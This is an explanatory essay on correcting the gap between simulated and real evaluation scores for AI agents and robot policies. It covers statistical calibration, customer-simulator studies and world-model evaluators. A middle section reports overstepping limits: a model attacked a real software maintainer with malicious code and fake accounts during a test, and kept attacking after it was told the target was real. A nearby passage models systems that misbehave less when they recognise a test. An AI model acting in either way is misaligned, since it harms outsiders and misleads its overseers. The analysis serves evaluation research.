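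A large sample may help less than its size suggests. Gu and Wang (2017), in *Scaled Gaussian Stochastic Process for Computer Model Calibration and Prediction*, give an example in which the simulator predicts the same value *θ* everywhere and the true *θ* is 0. Reality differs from the simulator by a smooth random function with a standard deviation of 1. When this function varied slowly, 200 observations favoured *θ* = 0 over *θ* = 1 by only 0.93 in log-likelihood, a factor of about 2.5. That is slightly less evidence than two independent observations would give, because the discrepancy shifts neighbouring observations together.

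Real conversations with a single agent are also weak evidence about how gaps differ between agents. A hundred such conversations all share that agent's gap, so they count as one noisy observation of how large an agent's gap can be.

### The simple machine

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, describes an invented machine that he and Jenný Brynjarsdóttir had studied in a 2014 paper. The machine turns effort *x* into work. The simulator assumes that work equals *βx*, but the real machine loses some work to friction:

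work = 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*).

The parameter *β* is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, where friction hardly matters. Its true value is 0.65.

An analyst who ignores the discrepancy would fit a straight line through the origin. The table shows the estimates of *β* and their standard deviations for two ranges of effort.

| Observations | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
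| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.529 |

Adding data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. With 91 observations in the lower range, the true value is more than six standard deviations from the estimate. The estimate also depends on which efforts the analyst happened to test.

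Adding a discrepancy term with a vague prior (a Gaussian process with mean zero) solves part of the problem. The distribution for *β* becomes much wider and no longer tightens around a wrong value, but in O'Hagan's example it still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, are good and improve with more data. Predictions at an effort of 6, outside that range, don't improve with more data, and predictions at higher efforts are worse.

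The next table shows why. The real machine does 1.18 units of work at an effort of 2 and 6.5 units at an effort of 20.

| Value of *β* | Simulator at 2 | Discrepancy at 2 | Simulator at 20 | Discrepancy at 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.18 | 10.0 | −3.5 |
| 0.565 | 1.13 | +0.05 | 11.3 | −4.8 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | −0.12 | 13.0 | −6.5 |

At an effort of 2, the discrepancy can be estimated from the data for any value of *β*, so the simulator's output plus the discrepancy is always right. At an effort of 20 there are no data, so the estimated discrepancy returns to its prior mean of zero and the prediction is just the simulator's output. Even with the true *β*, that is twice the work the machine does.

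Knowing something about the discrepancy's shape helps more than using a vague prior. Based on what an engineer knows about friction, O'Hagan imposes four conditions: the discrepancy and its slope are both zero at zero effort, and the discrepancy is falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These conditions make a parameter value of 0.565 less plausible, because the discrepancy would then have to rise at low efforts. O'Hagan concludes that better knowledge of the discrepancy improves the chance of finding the true parameter. But predicting outside the data also requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves there, which he calls "seriously challenging".

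The support company has some knowledge of this kind. If the agent solves a problem in its first reply, the customer's patience doesn't affect the outcome, so the gap should be small as long as the opening requests are realistic and the judge is accurate. The gap may grow with the number of customer messages. A prior that includes this pattern is more informative than one that allows any smooth curve, but the company should check the pattern against its real conversations.

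### Why predictions can converge when parameters do not

In 2016, Rui Tuo and Jeff Wu proved a theorem that formalizes the complaint about confounding. As Sung and Tuo explain, it concerns a simplified version of the method, in which the settings of the discrepancy's prior are fixed. As the data grow, the most probable value of the tuning parameter *θ* converges to the one that leaves the smallest discrepancy, measured by a norm that depends on the prior. Two analysts whose priors assume different degrees of smoothness can therefore reach different values of *θ* even with unlimited data. Kennedy and O'Hagan had themselves warned against treating their estimates as true physical values.

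The method's predictions are more reliable. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) proves that these predictions converge to the real system's average behaviour. An error in *θ* does not prevent this, because the estimated discrepancy shifts to offset it and the data determine the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy. The proof assumes a deterministic simulator that is fast enough to need no emulator, a covariance function from a common family, and test conditions within a fixed, bounded region.

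Confounding is therefore a weak objection to using the joint regression for the agent and the kinds of conversation the company has already tested. A stronger one is that convergence may take far more data than the company has. Suppose the gap grows linearly from zero for the easiest cases to 20 points for the hardest. With the variances assumed earlier for the support agent, and cases spread evenly over the range of difficulty, 100 pairs would give an estimate of this 20-point difference with a standard error of about 18 points. The company therefore couldn't tell such a gap from a constant one of 10 points.

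The company would need about 610 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 330 if it averaged unlimited simulated runs of each case, even though this is the simplest way a gap can vary. The *Discussion* of model discrepancy in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a software package for emulators, similarly warns that in an example with 11 observations, estimates of three unknown parameters will probably be imprecise unless the analyst has precise and reliable prior information about them.

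### Three ways to define the best setting

Statisticians have proposed several remedies for confounding. Three of the main ones favour tuning values that bring the simulator close to reality, but their methods and assumptions differ.

Tuo and Wu define *θ* as the value that minimises the average squared distance between simulator and reality over the test conditions. They first estimate reality from the physical data alone, then choose the *θ* that brings the simulator closest to that estimate. Sung and Tuo illustrate this with 31 noisy measurements of a wave and an imperfect simulator whose best setting is −0.179. The least-squares method gave −0.184, and Kennedy and O'Hagan's gave −0.082. Without a discrepancy term, the simulator's root-mean-square error would be about 0.58 at the least-squares setting and 0.76 at Kennedy and O'Hagan's.

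This method requires enough real data to estimate real-world results without the simulator. Gu and Wang object that this defeats the purpose of having a simulator, and that the method can predict poorly when observations are few. AI evaluators usually have few observations. The method also has no immediate Bayesian version, which makes it harder to produce an interval for a prediction.

Plumlee keeps the Bayesian model but restricts the discrepancy. If *θ* is the best setting in the least-squares sense, a small change in *θ* cannot bring the simulator closer to reality. In mathematical terms,

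average over *x* of [*δ*(*x*) × change in *η*(*x*, *θ*) per unit of *θ*] = 0.

The discrepancy is then orthogonal to the simulator's response to *θ*, meaning that a small adjustment of *θ* could not explain any of it. Plumlee builds this condition into the Gaussian process prior. The analyst must assume that one setting is best and that the simulator responds smoothly to *θ*, and must choose how to weight the test conditions. Gu (2022) points out in *RobustCalibration* that the condition holds at every extreme point of the squared distance, which can include settings far from the best.

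Gu and Wang's remedy, the scaled Gaussian process, changes the usual prior for the discrepancy to give more weight to discrepancies with a small average square. This makes settings that bring the simulator closer to reality more plausible, without assuming that the closest setting is the right one. The analyst estimates *θ* and the discrepancy together, so the predictions include uncertainty about both. This seems the most practical of the three for small samples, but it assumes that a well-tuned simulator is close to reality, and the analyst has to decide how strongly to favour small discrepancies.

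For the simple machine, none of these definitions gives the true value of 0.65. The least-squares value is 0.565 for efforts from 0.1 to 4. The orthogonality condition also rules out 0.65, because the discrepancy there is negative at every effort and so can't average to zero. The scaled process favours values near 0.565 for the same reason.

This matters little for an AI evaluation, because cooperativeness on a scale from 0 to 1 has no true physical value and the company only wants the setting that makes its simulator most realistic. But the setting that works best for the current agent may not work best for the next one, just as the machine's best value falls to 0.529 when the efforts run from 2 to 6.

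### Predicting beyond the tested conditions

A simulator with wrong parameter values can predict very well within the tested range but less well beyond it. In Plumlee's example, a ball starts at a height of 8 with a downward speed of 1, gravity is 10, and the simulator omits air resistance. If the analyst sets the speed to 1.5 and gravity to 6, the simulated height stays within about 0.12 of the real height for the first unit of time. With the true values, the simulated height is 1.5 too low by the end of that period. At time 1.5, however, the simulator with the wrong values puts the ball at −1.0, while its real height is 0.14.

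O'Hagan gives a similar example with an object that heats up and then cools. Its temperature peaks at 12.2 at time 2.24. He fitted an imperfect formula, with no discrepancy term, to 91 observations from three periods.

| Period observed | Estimated peak temperature | Estimated time of peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 1 | 19.4 ± 1.6 | 5.00 ± 0.47 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 14.8 ± 0.4 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 11.9 ± 0.1 | 2.52 ± 0.04 |
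| True value | 12.2 | 2.24 |

The first two fits predict a peak that lies beyond their data, and their intervals are far too narrow. The last fit has data that include the peak and comes much closer, but its intervals are still too narrow.

What has changed since the real trials determines whether an AI evaluation predicts within or beyond its data. The table lists some changes the support company might make.

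| Change | What the company has to assume about the gap |
| --- | --- |
| A different mix of familiar requests | Each kind of request keeps its old gap |
| A new kind of request, such as cancellations | Its gap resembles those of other requests |
| New customers, such as a launch in another country | Customers are as cooperative as before, and the remaining gap is the same |
| New tools | The simulated tools fail in the same ways as the new ones |
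| A new model behind the agent | Its gap resembles those of earlier models |

Only the first change keeps the company within the range its data covers, and even then it needs real trials of each kind of request. For new customers or tools, it can still measure some settings directly. A new model is harder because the company is replacing the system it is evaluating.

Smoothness also helps little with a new model. A Gaussian process can predict a fall from 2.2 metres because someone has tested heights above and below it. There is no obvious scale like height that places one language model between two others. Developers could rank models by general ability, but each new model is usually meant to be better than all the earlier ones, so it would fall outside the range already tested.

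The usual alternative is to assume that the new system's gap comes from the same distribution as the earlier gaps, as in the earlier calculation with four agents. Statisticians call such systems exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. This assumption may be wrong if the gaps have a trend. Suppose the four gaps had arrived in the order −12, −11, −9 and −8 points. The next gap should be −10 points, give or take 6.5, if the agents are exchangeable, but −6.5, give or take 2.2, if the gaps follow a straight-line trend. Four gaps are too few to choose between these models with confidence, and the company's forecast depends on the choice.

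### When the gap depends on the system

A system that behaves differently when it suspects a test makes the gap partly a property of the system. Suppose a model recognises a simulation as a test in a share *q* of cases. It misbehaves at rate *b* in those cases and at rate *a* in the others. If it never suspects a test in real use, and nothing else differs, then

simulated rate = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

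real rate − simulated rate = *q* × (*a* − *b*).

Suppose two models each misbehave in 2% of real conversations and never when they recognise a test. The older model recognises 10% of simulations, so its simulated rate is 1.8%. The newer one recognises 90%, so its simulated rate is 0.2%. The newer model looks nine times safer in simulation, though the real rates are the same. A correction learned from the older model would multiply the newer model's simulated rate by 1.11 and predict a real rate of 0.22%, not 2%.

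More simulations, or more real trials of the older model, would not reveal this error. To include *q* in the regression, an analyst would have to measure it, and the measured value can depend heavily on the method.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

An incident in July 2026 led to an experiment on whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has been told about its surroundings. The UK AI Security Institute had asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, in a test that had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Its reasoning referred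 to the people it was attacking as simulated.

In October, the institute published a replay of that run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The replay tested whether the model would have stopped if it had had better information. Software for long tasks periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits to it, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated its tools' responses so that the replay could not harm anyone.

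Mythos 5 attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits giving facts about the target. The edits did change its answers to direct questions, and after about four, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

This is good evidence against the idea that the model would have behaved well if someone had told it the truth. It is weaker evidence that the model's beliefs made no difference, because the model may not have accepted what it was told. After the edits, Mythos 5 still sometimes described the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue its task.

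The replay also can't supply a gap for a regression, because it compared simulations with different summaries rather than a simulated rate with a real one. It began when the model was already about to attack, so the attack rate is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would reach that point. Because the model attacked every time, the replay could not have detected a modest weakening of its tendency to attack. The result also covers only one incident and one kind of task.

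Even a well-measured gap for Mythos 5 might not carry over to other models. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in 1% or less. But Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real tools. Anthropic's more recent models were far more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested.

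The low rates of these recent models could therefore come from better training, from recognising the test, or from both. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training. Anthropic and the institute disagree on the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The explanation matters for a regression because the models' real rates also fell if training improved them, but the gap grew if they only recognised the test.

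The same experiment shows how hard it is to measure *q*. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test without prompting in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards about the scenario's purpose, it identified the scenario as an alignment test in 45% of its answers. For a model that always behaves well when it recognises a test, the lower figure would raise the estimated real rate by 2% and the higher one by 82%. Asking about the purpose may prompt the suspicion, so neither figure is clearly the right one to use.

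This problem is probably less severe for an ordinary success rate. For example, a support agent is unlikely to solve more refund problems when it detects signs of a test. The problem affects estimates of rare misbehaviour more, and those estimates also have the fewest real trials.

### Fitting earlier systems and predicting the next

The decisive check on whether the gap carries over is to make the regression predict systems it hasn't seen. A developer with a record of simulated and real results could proceed as follows:

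1. Fit the regression to the first few systems only.
2. Add the next system's simulated results and, if the method will normally have them, its first few real trials.
3. Calculate an interval for that system's real success rate.
4. Compare the interval with the rate later measured in heavy use.
5. Add the system to the record, move on to the next, and count how many intervals contain the real rate.

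In a related check, the developer leaves out each system in turn and predicts it from all the others. This makes fuller use of a short record, but it uses later systems to help predict earlier ones, which is impossible in practice. In either check, the developer has to leave out whole systems, because leaving out only some of an agent's conversations would be too easy a test, like leaving out single drops in the falling-ball experiment. If several systems are closely related, the developer should leave out all of them together.

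The main difficulty is that each system counts as only one prediction. The table shows the chance of at most one miss, assuming misses are independent.

| Systems predicted | True coverage 95% | True coverage 80% | True coverage 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 98% | 74% | 34% |
| 10 | 91% | 38% | 5% |
| 20 | 74% | 7% | Under 0.1% |

Testing a method on five systems can show that it is very bad, but cannot distinguish 95% coverage from 80%. For example, if the company predicts the gap for each of the four invented agents from the other three, with intervals of ±1.96 estimated standard deviations, all four intervals contain the actual gap. Yet even if the gaps come from a normal distribution, intervals calculated this way from three gaps would contain a new one only 81% of the time, because three gaps give such a poor estimate of the spread.

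The real success rates also have to be measured precisely, because sampling error can hide much of the error in the regression's intervals. Suppose the regression assumes that gaps vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points when the true figure is 4. Its 95% intervals would contain the true success rate only 67% of the time. But if the developer measures each real rate from 100 conversations and widens the intervals to allow for sampling error, they would contain the measured rate 89% of the time.

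Coverage alone is also too weak a test, because an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the real rate. The joint regression should produce narrower intervals than the new system's real trials do on their own, and those intervals should still contain the real rate in about the stated percentage of cases.

Some published work comes close to this design. OpenAI's regression for Challenging Prompts used three releases to predict the fourth, but it gave forecasts without intervals, so its coverage can't be measured. Landesberg and Narayan applied a grading correction from one language model to others, and it failed badly for a model instructed to be unhelpful.

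The harassment rates from OpenAI's simulations illustrate a simple version. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the real rates were 1.82 and 1.92 times the forecasts. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 by the geometric mean of those two ratios gives 68, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But a 95% interval that allows for having only two earlier releases runs from about 39 to 119. The example is also favourable, because it was chosen after the results were known and from a category in which the bias happened to be fairly steady.

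## How closely simulated AI scores have tracked real ones

A simulator can match reality in two ways. It can rank systems in the same order as their real-world performance, and it can predict which individual cases a system will fail. Robotics studies usually report the first kind of agreement, as a correlation between simulated and real success rates, but a simulator can have one kind without any of the other.

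### Ranking systems and predicting failures

In this invented example, a company runs four agents on 100 cases each, once in simulation and once in reality.

| Agent | Simulated successes | Real successes | Successes in both | Cases with the same result | Case-by-case correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 42 | 54 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 56 | 62 | 0 |
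| D | 90 | 80 | 72 | 74 | 0 |

The correlation between simulated and real success rates across the four agents is exactly 1. But for any one agent, a case that failed in simulation is as likely to succeed in reality as one that succeeded in simulation. Agent D's simulated and real results match in 74 cases only because it rarely fails in either setting.

The joint regression can use this simulator because the gap is −10 points for every agent, so the results for A, B and C are enough to predict D's real success rate from its simulated one. The simulator does not improve the corrected average, which requires simulated and real results to be correlated across individual cases. SureSim, for instance, reduced the number of robot trials needed when that correlation was 0.72 or 0.59, but not when it was −0.05.

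Conversely, a simulator can match real results closely case by case and still rank agents wrongly. Suppose agent E succeeds in 80 simulated cases and 70 real ones, and all 70 are among the 80. Agent F succeeds in 72 simulated cases and 75 real ones, and all 72 are among the 75. The case-by-case correlations are 0.76 and 0.93, which is excellent for the corrected average. But the simulator ranks E above F, although F does better in the real cases. The real scores differ from the simulated ones by −10 points for E and +3 for F, which is a poor guide to the gap for a third agent.

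Even a perfect ranking does not show how good the systems are. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two options tested side by side. If their success rates are 0.9 and 0.8, only the first succeeds in 18% of rounds and only the second in 8%. Success rates of 0.2 and 0.1 give the same two percentages, so no record of which option is ahead can distinguish the two cases. In one experiment, repeated tests of a language model identified the same best method for recovering from a failed task 85.4% of the time, but the chosen method worked only 1.4% of the time. The results matched because every method had failed and tied for first place.

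The correlation between simulated and real scores also depends on how much the systems differ. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation is 0.99 if the systems' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, but falls to 0.71 if that standard deviation is 3 points, as it might be for successive versions of one product. Errors can be much larger. On *SO-101 Bench*, the gap between simulation and reality ranged from 9 to 31 points, so two policies less than 22 points apart in simulation could rank in the opposite order on the real robot.

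### Simulated customers and people on τ-bench

τ-bench is a set of 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer from written instructions, and the agent looks up and changes records in a database. A program then checks the result, mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer with people.

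Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 customer simulators with 451 people on all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose language models that played the customer, reaching as high as 77.8%.

The simulated customers were easier to help. They gave more of the necessary details at the start, and they rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People used polite words in about 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

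Four of the simulators were models fine-tuned to imitate people, and all four gave success rates below the human figure. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, describes earlier work in which simulators trained on real conversations also substantially lowered the apparent performance of AI assistants, and credits them with exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the low scores in their own study to the fine-tuned models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so a simulator that produces lower scores is not necessarily more realistic.

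Making a simulator behave more like people can make its scores less accurate. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told the simulator, GPT-5-mini, to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. They grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the absolute gap between simulated and human success rates across the groups. The instructions made the simulator less polite, as intended, but the average gap grew from 18 to 29 points.

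Part of such an average gap is sampling noise, because chance differences don't cancel out when their signs are ignored. On the full set of tasks, two batches of human participants differed by 8.1 points on this measure. GPT-4o, the best of the 16 simulators in the main comparison, had an average gap of 9.6 points, and the worst had 22. The best simulators' true gaps from people may therefore be smaller than their measured gaps.

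The benchmark's definition of success is another source of disagreement. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and rated 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants could be wrong about what had happened in the database, so their ratings are not the true result either. But a company that cares about customers' opinions would have to correct for this difference as well as for the difference between simulated and real customers.

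### Why one constant cannot correct the gap

The second study, *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It also tested how much the choice of simulator matters by running GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks with each of four language models as the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If a company upgrades the model that simulates its customers, a gap between simulated and real scores measured with the old model may no longer apply.

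For the tests with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks that the agent had attempted in five simulated runs each. They took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. The table compares this rate with the results of US participants who spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English.

| US participants | Real success rate | Real minus simulated rate | Average size of the gap across difficulty levels |
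| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | +0.6 points | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | −10.6 points | 20.3 points |
| Both groups | 45.2% | −4.8 points | 15.1 points |

For speakers of Standard American English, the average simulated score almost exactly matched the real one, but only because errors at different levels of difficulty cancelled out. Across both groups, people succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0% on tasks with a 60% simulated success rate.

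Subtracting the average gap of 4.8 points from each prediction would fix neither error and would make both harder to interpret. The corrected predictions would be about −5% for the hardest tasks and 55% for the moderate ones. Adding a constant on the log-odds scale would not help either, because it also moves every rate in the same direction, and the two gaps have opposite signs.

Part of the change of sign comes from how the researchers measured difficulty. A task with no successes in five simulated runs may have had that result by chance. If the tasks' true simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, such tasks would succeed about 14% of the time in further runs. Chance could then explain almost half of the 31-point gap on the hardest tasks. Under the same assumption, it would explain only about 3 of the 21 points at the 60% level. Each level also has only three tasks, so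 a few unusual ones could have a large effect.

The difference between dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was larger among older participants, with success rates of 52.1% and 33.4% for those aged 55 and over. Differences between countries, which the study measured only among people aged 18 to 34, were smaller and not statistically significant.

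The right average correction also depends on the mix of customers. With equal numbers from the two US groups, the average gap would be −5 points, but if 80% of customers spoke African American Vernacular English, it would be about −8.

The joint regression can handle this by letting the gap between simulated and real scores depend on difficulty and customer group. If simulated scores exaggerate the difference between easy and hard tasks, Kennedy and O'Hagan's scale factor could even let the gap change sign with difficulty. But estimating these effects requires a lot of real data. The US part of the study had nearly 900 conversations. With only 100, split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the difference in success rates would be about 10 points, almost as large as the difference itself.

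Both studies are also limited as evidence about real use, because the participants were playing a role. In a sample of failed conversations, *Lost in Simulation* attributes 62% of the failures with human participants to the customer alone and 24% to the agent alone. With simulated customers, the figures were 40% and 49%. Real customers may make fewer mistakes about their own orders than participants make about invented ones, but they may also be less patient. Neither study shows how large the gap would be with real customers.

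Neither study shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each study. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That would also measure the gap between simulated and real scores for several agents, which a joint regression needs to predict the gap for a new one.

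### World models as robot evaluators

The evidence about ranking is better in robotics. Much of it comes from world models, which learn from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. The robot's policy can then act in generated video instead of a physics simulator.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their world model, HF-WM, with six policies from RoboArena, which compares policies on real robots. Each policy had attempted the same 90 sessions. HF-WM generated a video of each attempt from the first camera image and the policy's sequence of actions. GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

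The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, with an average error of 2.4 points. The predicted ranking matched the real one, except that it tied two policies whose real results differed by one success. With only six policies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.84 to 0.998, but even 0.84 would be strong.

Tu and colleagues do not report how often a session's predicted result matched its real one. The results may often have matched, since the average error was small. If a policy's true success rate were 50% in both settings but the individual results were unrelated, its two measured rates over 90 sessions would typically differ by about 6 points. A small error is weaker evidence of matching for policies that rarely succeed, because their measured rates vary less by chance.

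The main limitation of this result is that HF-WM replayed actions the policies had already chosen. A policy normally chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so an action sequence can contain clues about the outcome. For example, if the gripper goes back down to the same spot, the first grasp probably failed. Replay also can't replace real trials if a developer has to run the robot to get the actions.

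### Imagined successes

A world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may show an object rising with the gripper even though the grasp missed. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by altering recorded actions so that some would fail, then using human judgments of faulty videos to train their world model to produce more plausible ones.

The test of DreamTrue replayed 240 attempts by four policies at three tasks, each in an easy and a hard version, and compared the results with those of an earlier world model, Ctrl-World. The ground truth was a simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, and DreamTrue's training data included other recordings from it. The test therefore shows how well one simulated environment can reproduce another, and the gap to a real robot could be larger. The case-by-case correlations in the table are calculated from the published counts of right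 and wrong predictions.

| Measure | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures shown as successes, out of 144 | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures, out of 96 | 13 | 11 |
| Error in the overall success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Correlation across 24 combinations of policy, task and version | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Case-by-case correlation | 0.67 | 0.80 |

DreamTrue got 23 of the 240 attempts wrong, but its overall success rate is almost exactly right because its false successes and false failures nearly cancel out. For both world models, the case-by-case correlation is lower than the correlation across groups. It is still high enough to be useful. By the earlier variance formula, a correlation of 0.80 with unlimited simulation would make 100 real trials as informative as about 280. But these results also come from replays, and the correlation includes differences between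 the four policies, which would not help an evaluator estimate the success rate of a single policy.

Ctrl-World's errors also show why correcting every robot policy's simulated score by the same amount can fail. On the line that Li and colleagues fitted to its results, a policy with a true success rate of 10% gets a predicted rate of about 18%, while one with a true rate of 90% gets about 91%. The overestimate is larger for weak policies because they fail more often, so Ctrl-World has more failures to wrongly show as successes. A regression with a scale factor and a constant could correct this pattern if the next policy follows the same line.

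### Running the policy inside the world model

In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses its actions from images the world model generates, so a developer doesn't need a recording of a real attempt. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a world model trained on a robot's autonomous play. Its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.877 with real ones across policies with different designs, training data and tasks. The rival world models made large errors because they showed the robot succeeding where it would really fail.

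Each policy ran 50 times in the world model and 20 times on the robot, so noise alone would have kept the correlation below 1. For example, if the policies' true success rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect world model would reach a correlation of only about 0.91. The reported correlation therefore probably understates how closely the world model tracked the robot, though 20 trials per policy are too few to show small systematic errors.

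Conventional physics simulators can also track differences between policies. *RoboLab* tested policies trained only on real-world data and found that their simulated scores correlated with their scores on a real-world benchmark. The correlation is between whole benchmarks, so it supports ranking policies but provides no paired trials for the corrected average.

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge a world model mainly by how well simulated and real success rates correlate across policies. They also had people compare each complete generated attempt with the real attempt that started from the same position. A generated attempt scored 3 if it had the right outcome and looked realistic, 2 if it had the right outcome but looked flawed, 1 if it looked stable but had the wrong outcome, and 0 if both the outcome and the appearance were wrong.

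This scale distinguishes videos that look convincing from those that predict correctly. Ma and colleagues conclude from more than 324,000 generated video segments, each a small part of a complete attempt, that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long attempt matters more than short-term visual realism. Looking realistic did not guarantee correct predictions in OpenAI's replayed conversations either.

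### Right success rates with the wrong failures

A world model can also predict the right success rate but the wrong kinds of failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran policies inside seven world models and compared the policies' failures there with those in two conventional simulators and on a humanoid robot. It distinguished planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. On the 20 RoboTwin tasks, the predicted frequencies of these failures were off by an average of 15.9 points for the best world model and 33.5 for the worst.

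The researchers also recorded the stage at which each attempt failed, such as grasping, carrying or placing. All seven world models, including the one that best tracked overall success rates, were poor at predicting which policies would fail most often at each stage. That model might still help a developer choose the better policy, but a developer who used it to decide what to fix could end up improving the wrong part of the policy.

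For the last test, Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped sharply in the conventional simulator, for instance because a basket had moved. On the RoboTwin pairs, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the drop. A world model would also understate it if its success rate dropped only after the object had moved a few centimetres further, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the world models barely respond to moved objects.

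Either error is a problem for a joint regression because it makes the gap change abruptly from one scene to the next. Suppose moving the basket lowers a policy's real success rate from 80% to 20%, but its simulated rate only from 80% to 70%. The gap goes from zero to −50 points. A smooth discrepancy fitted to trials with the basket in its usual place would predict almost no gap in the new position, and the interval would probably be too narrow. The developer needs real trials with the basket moved to detect the drop.
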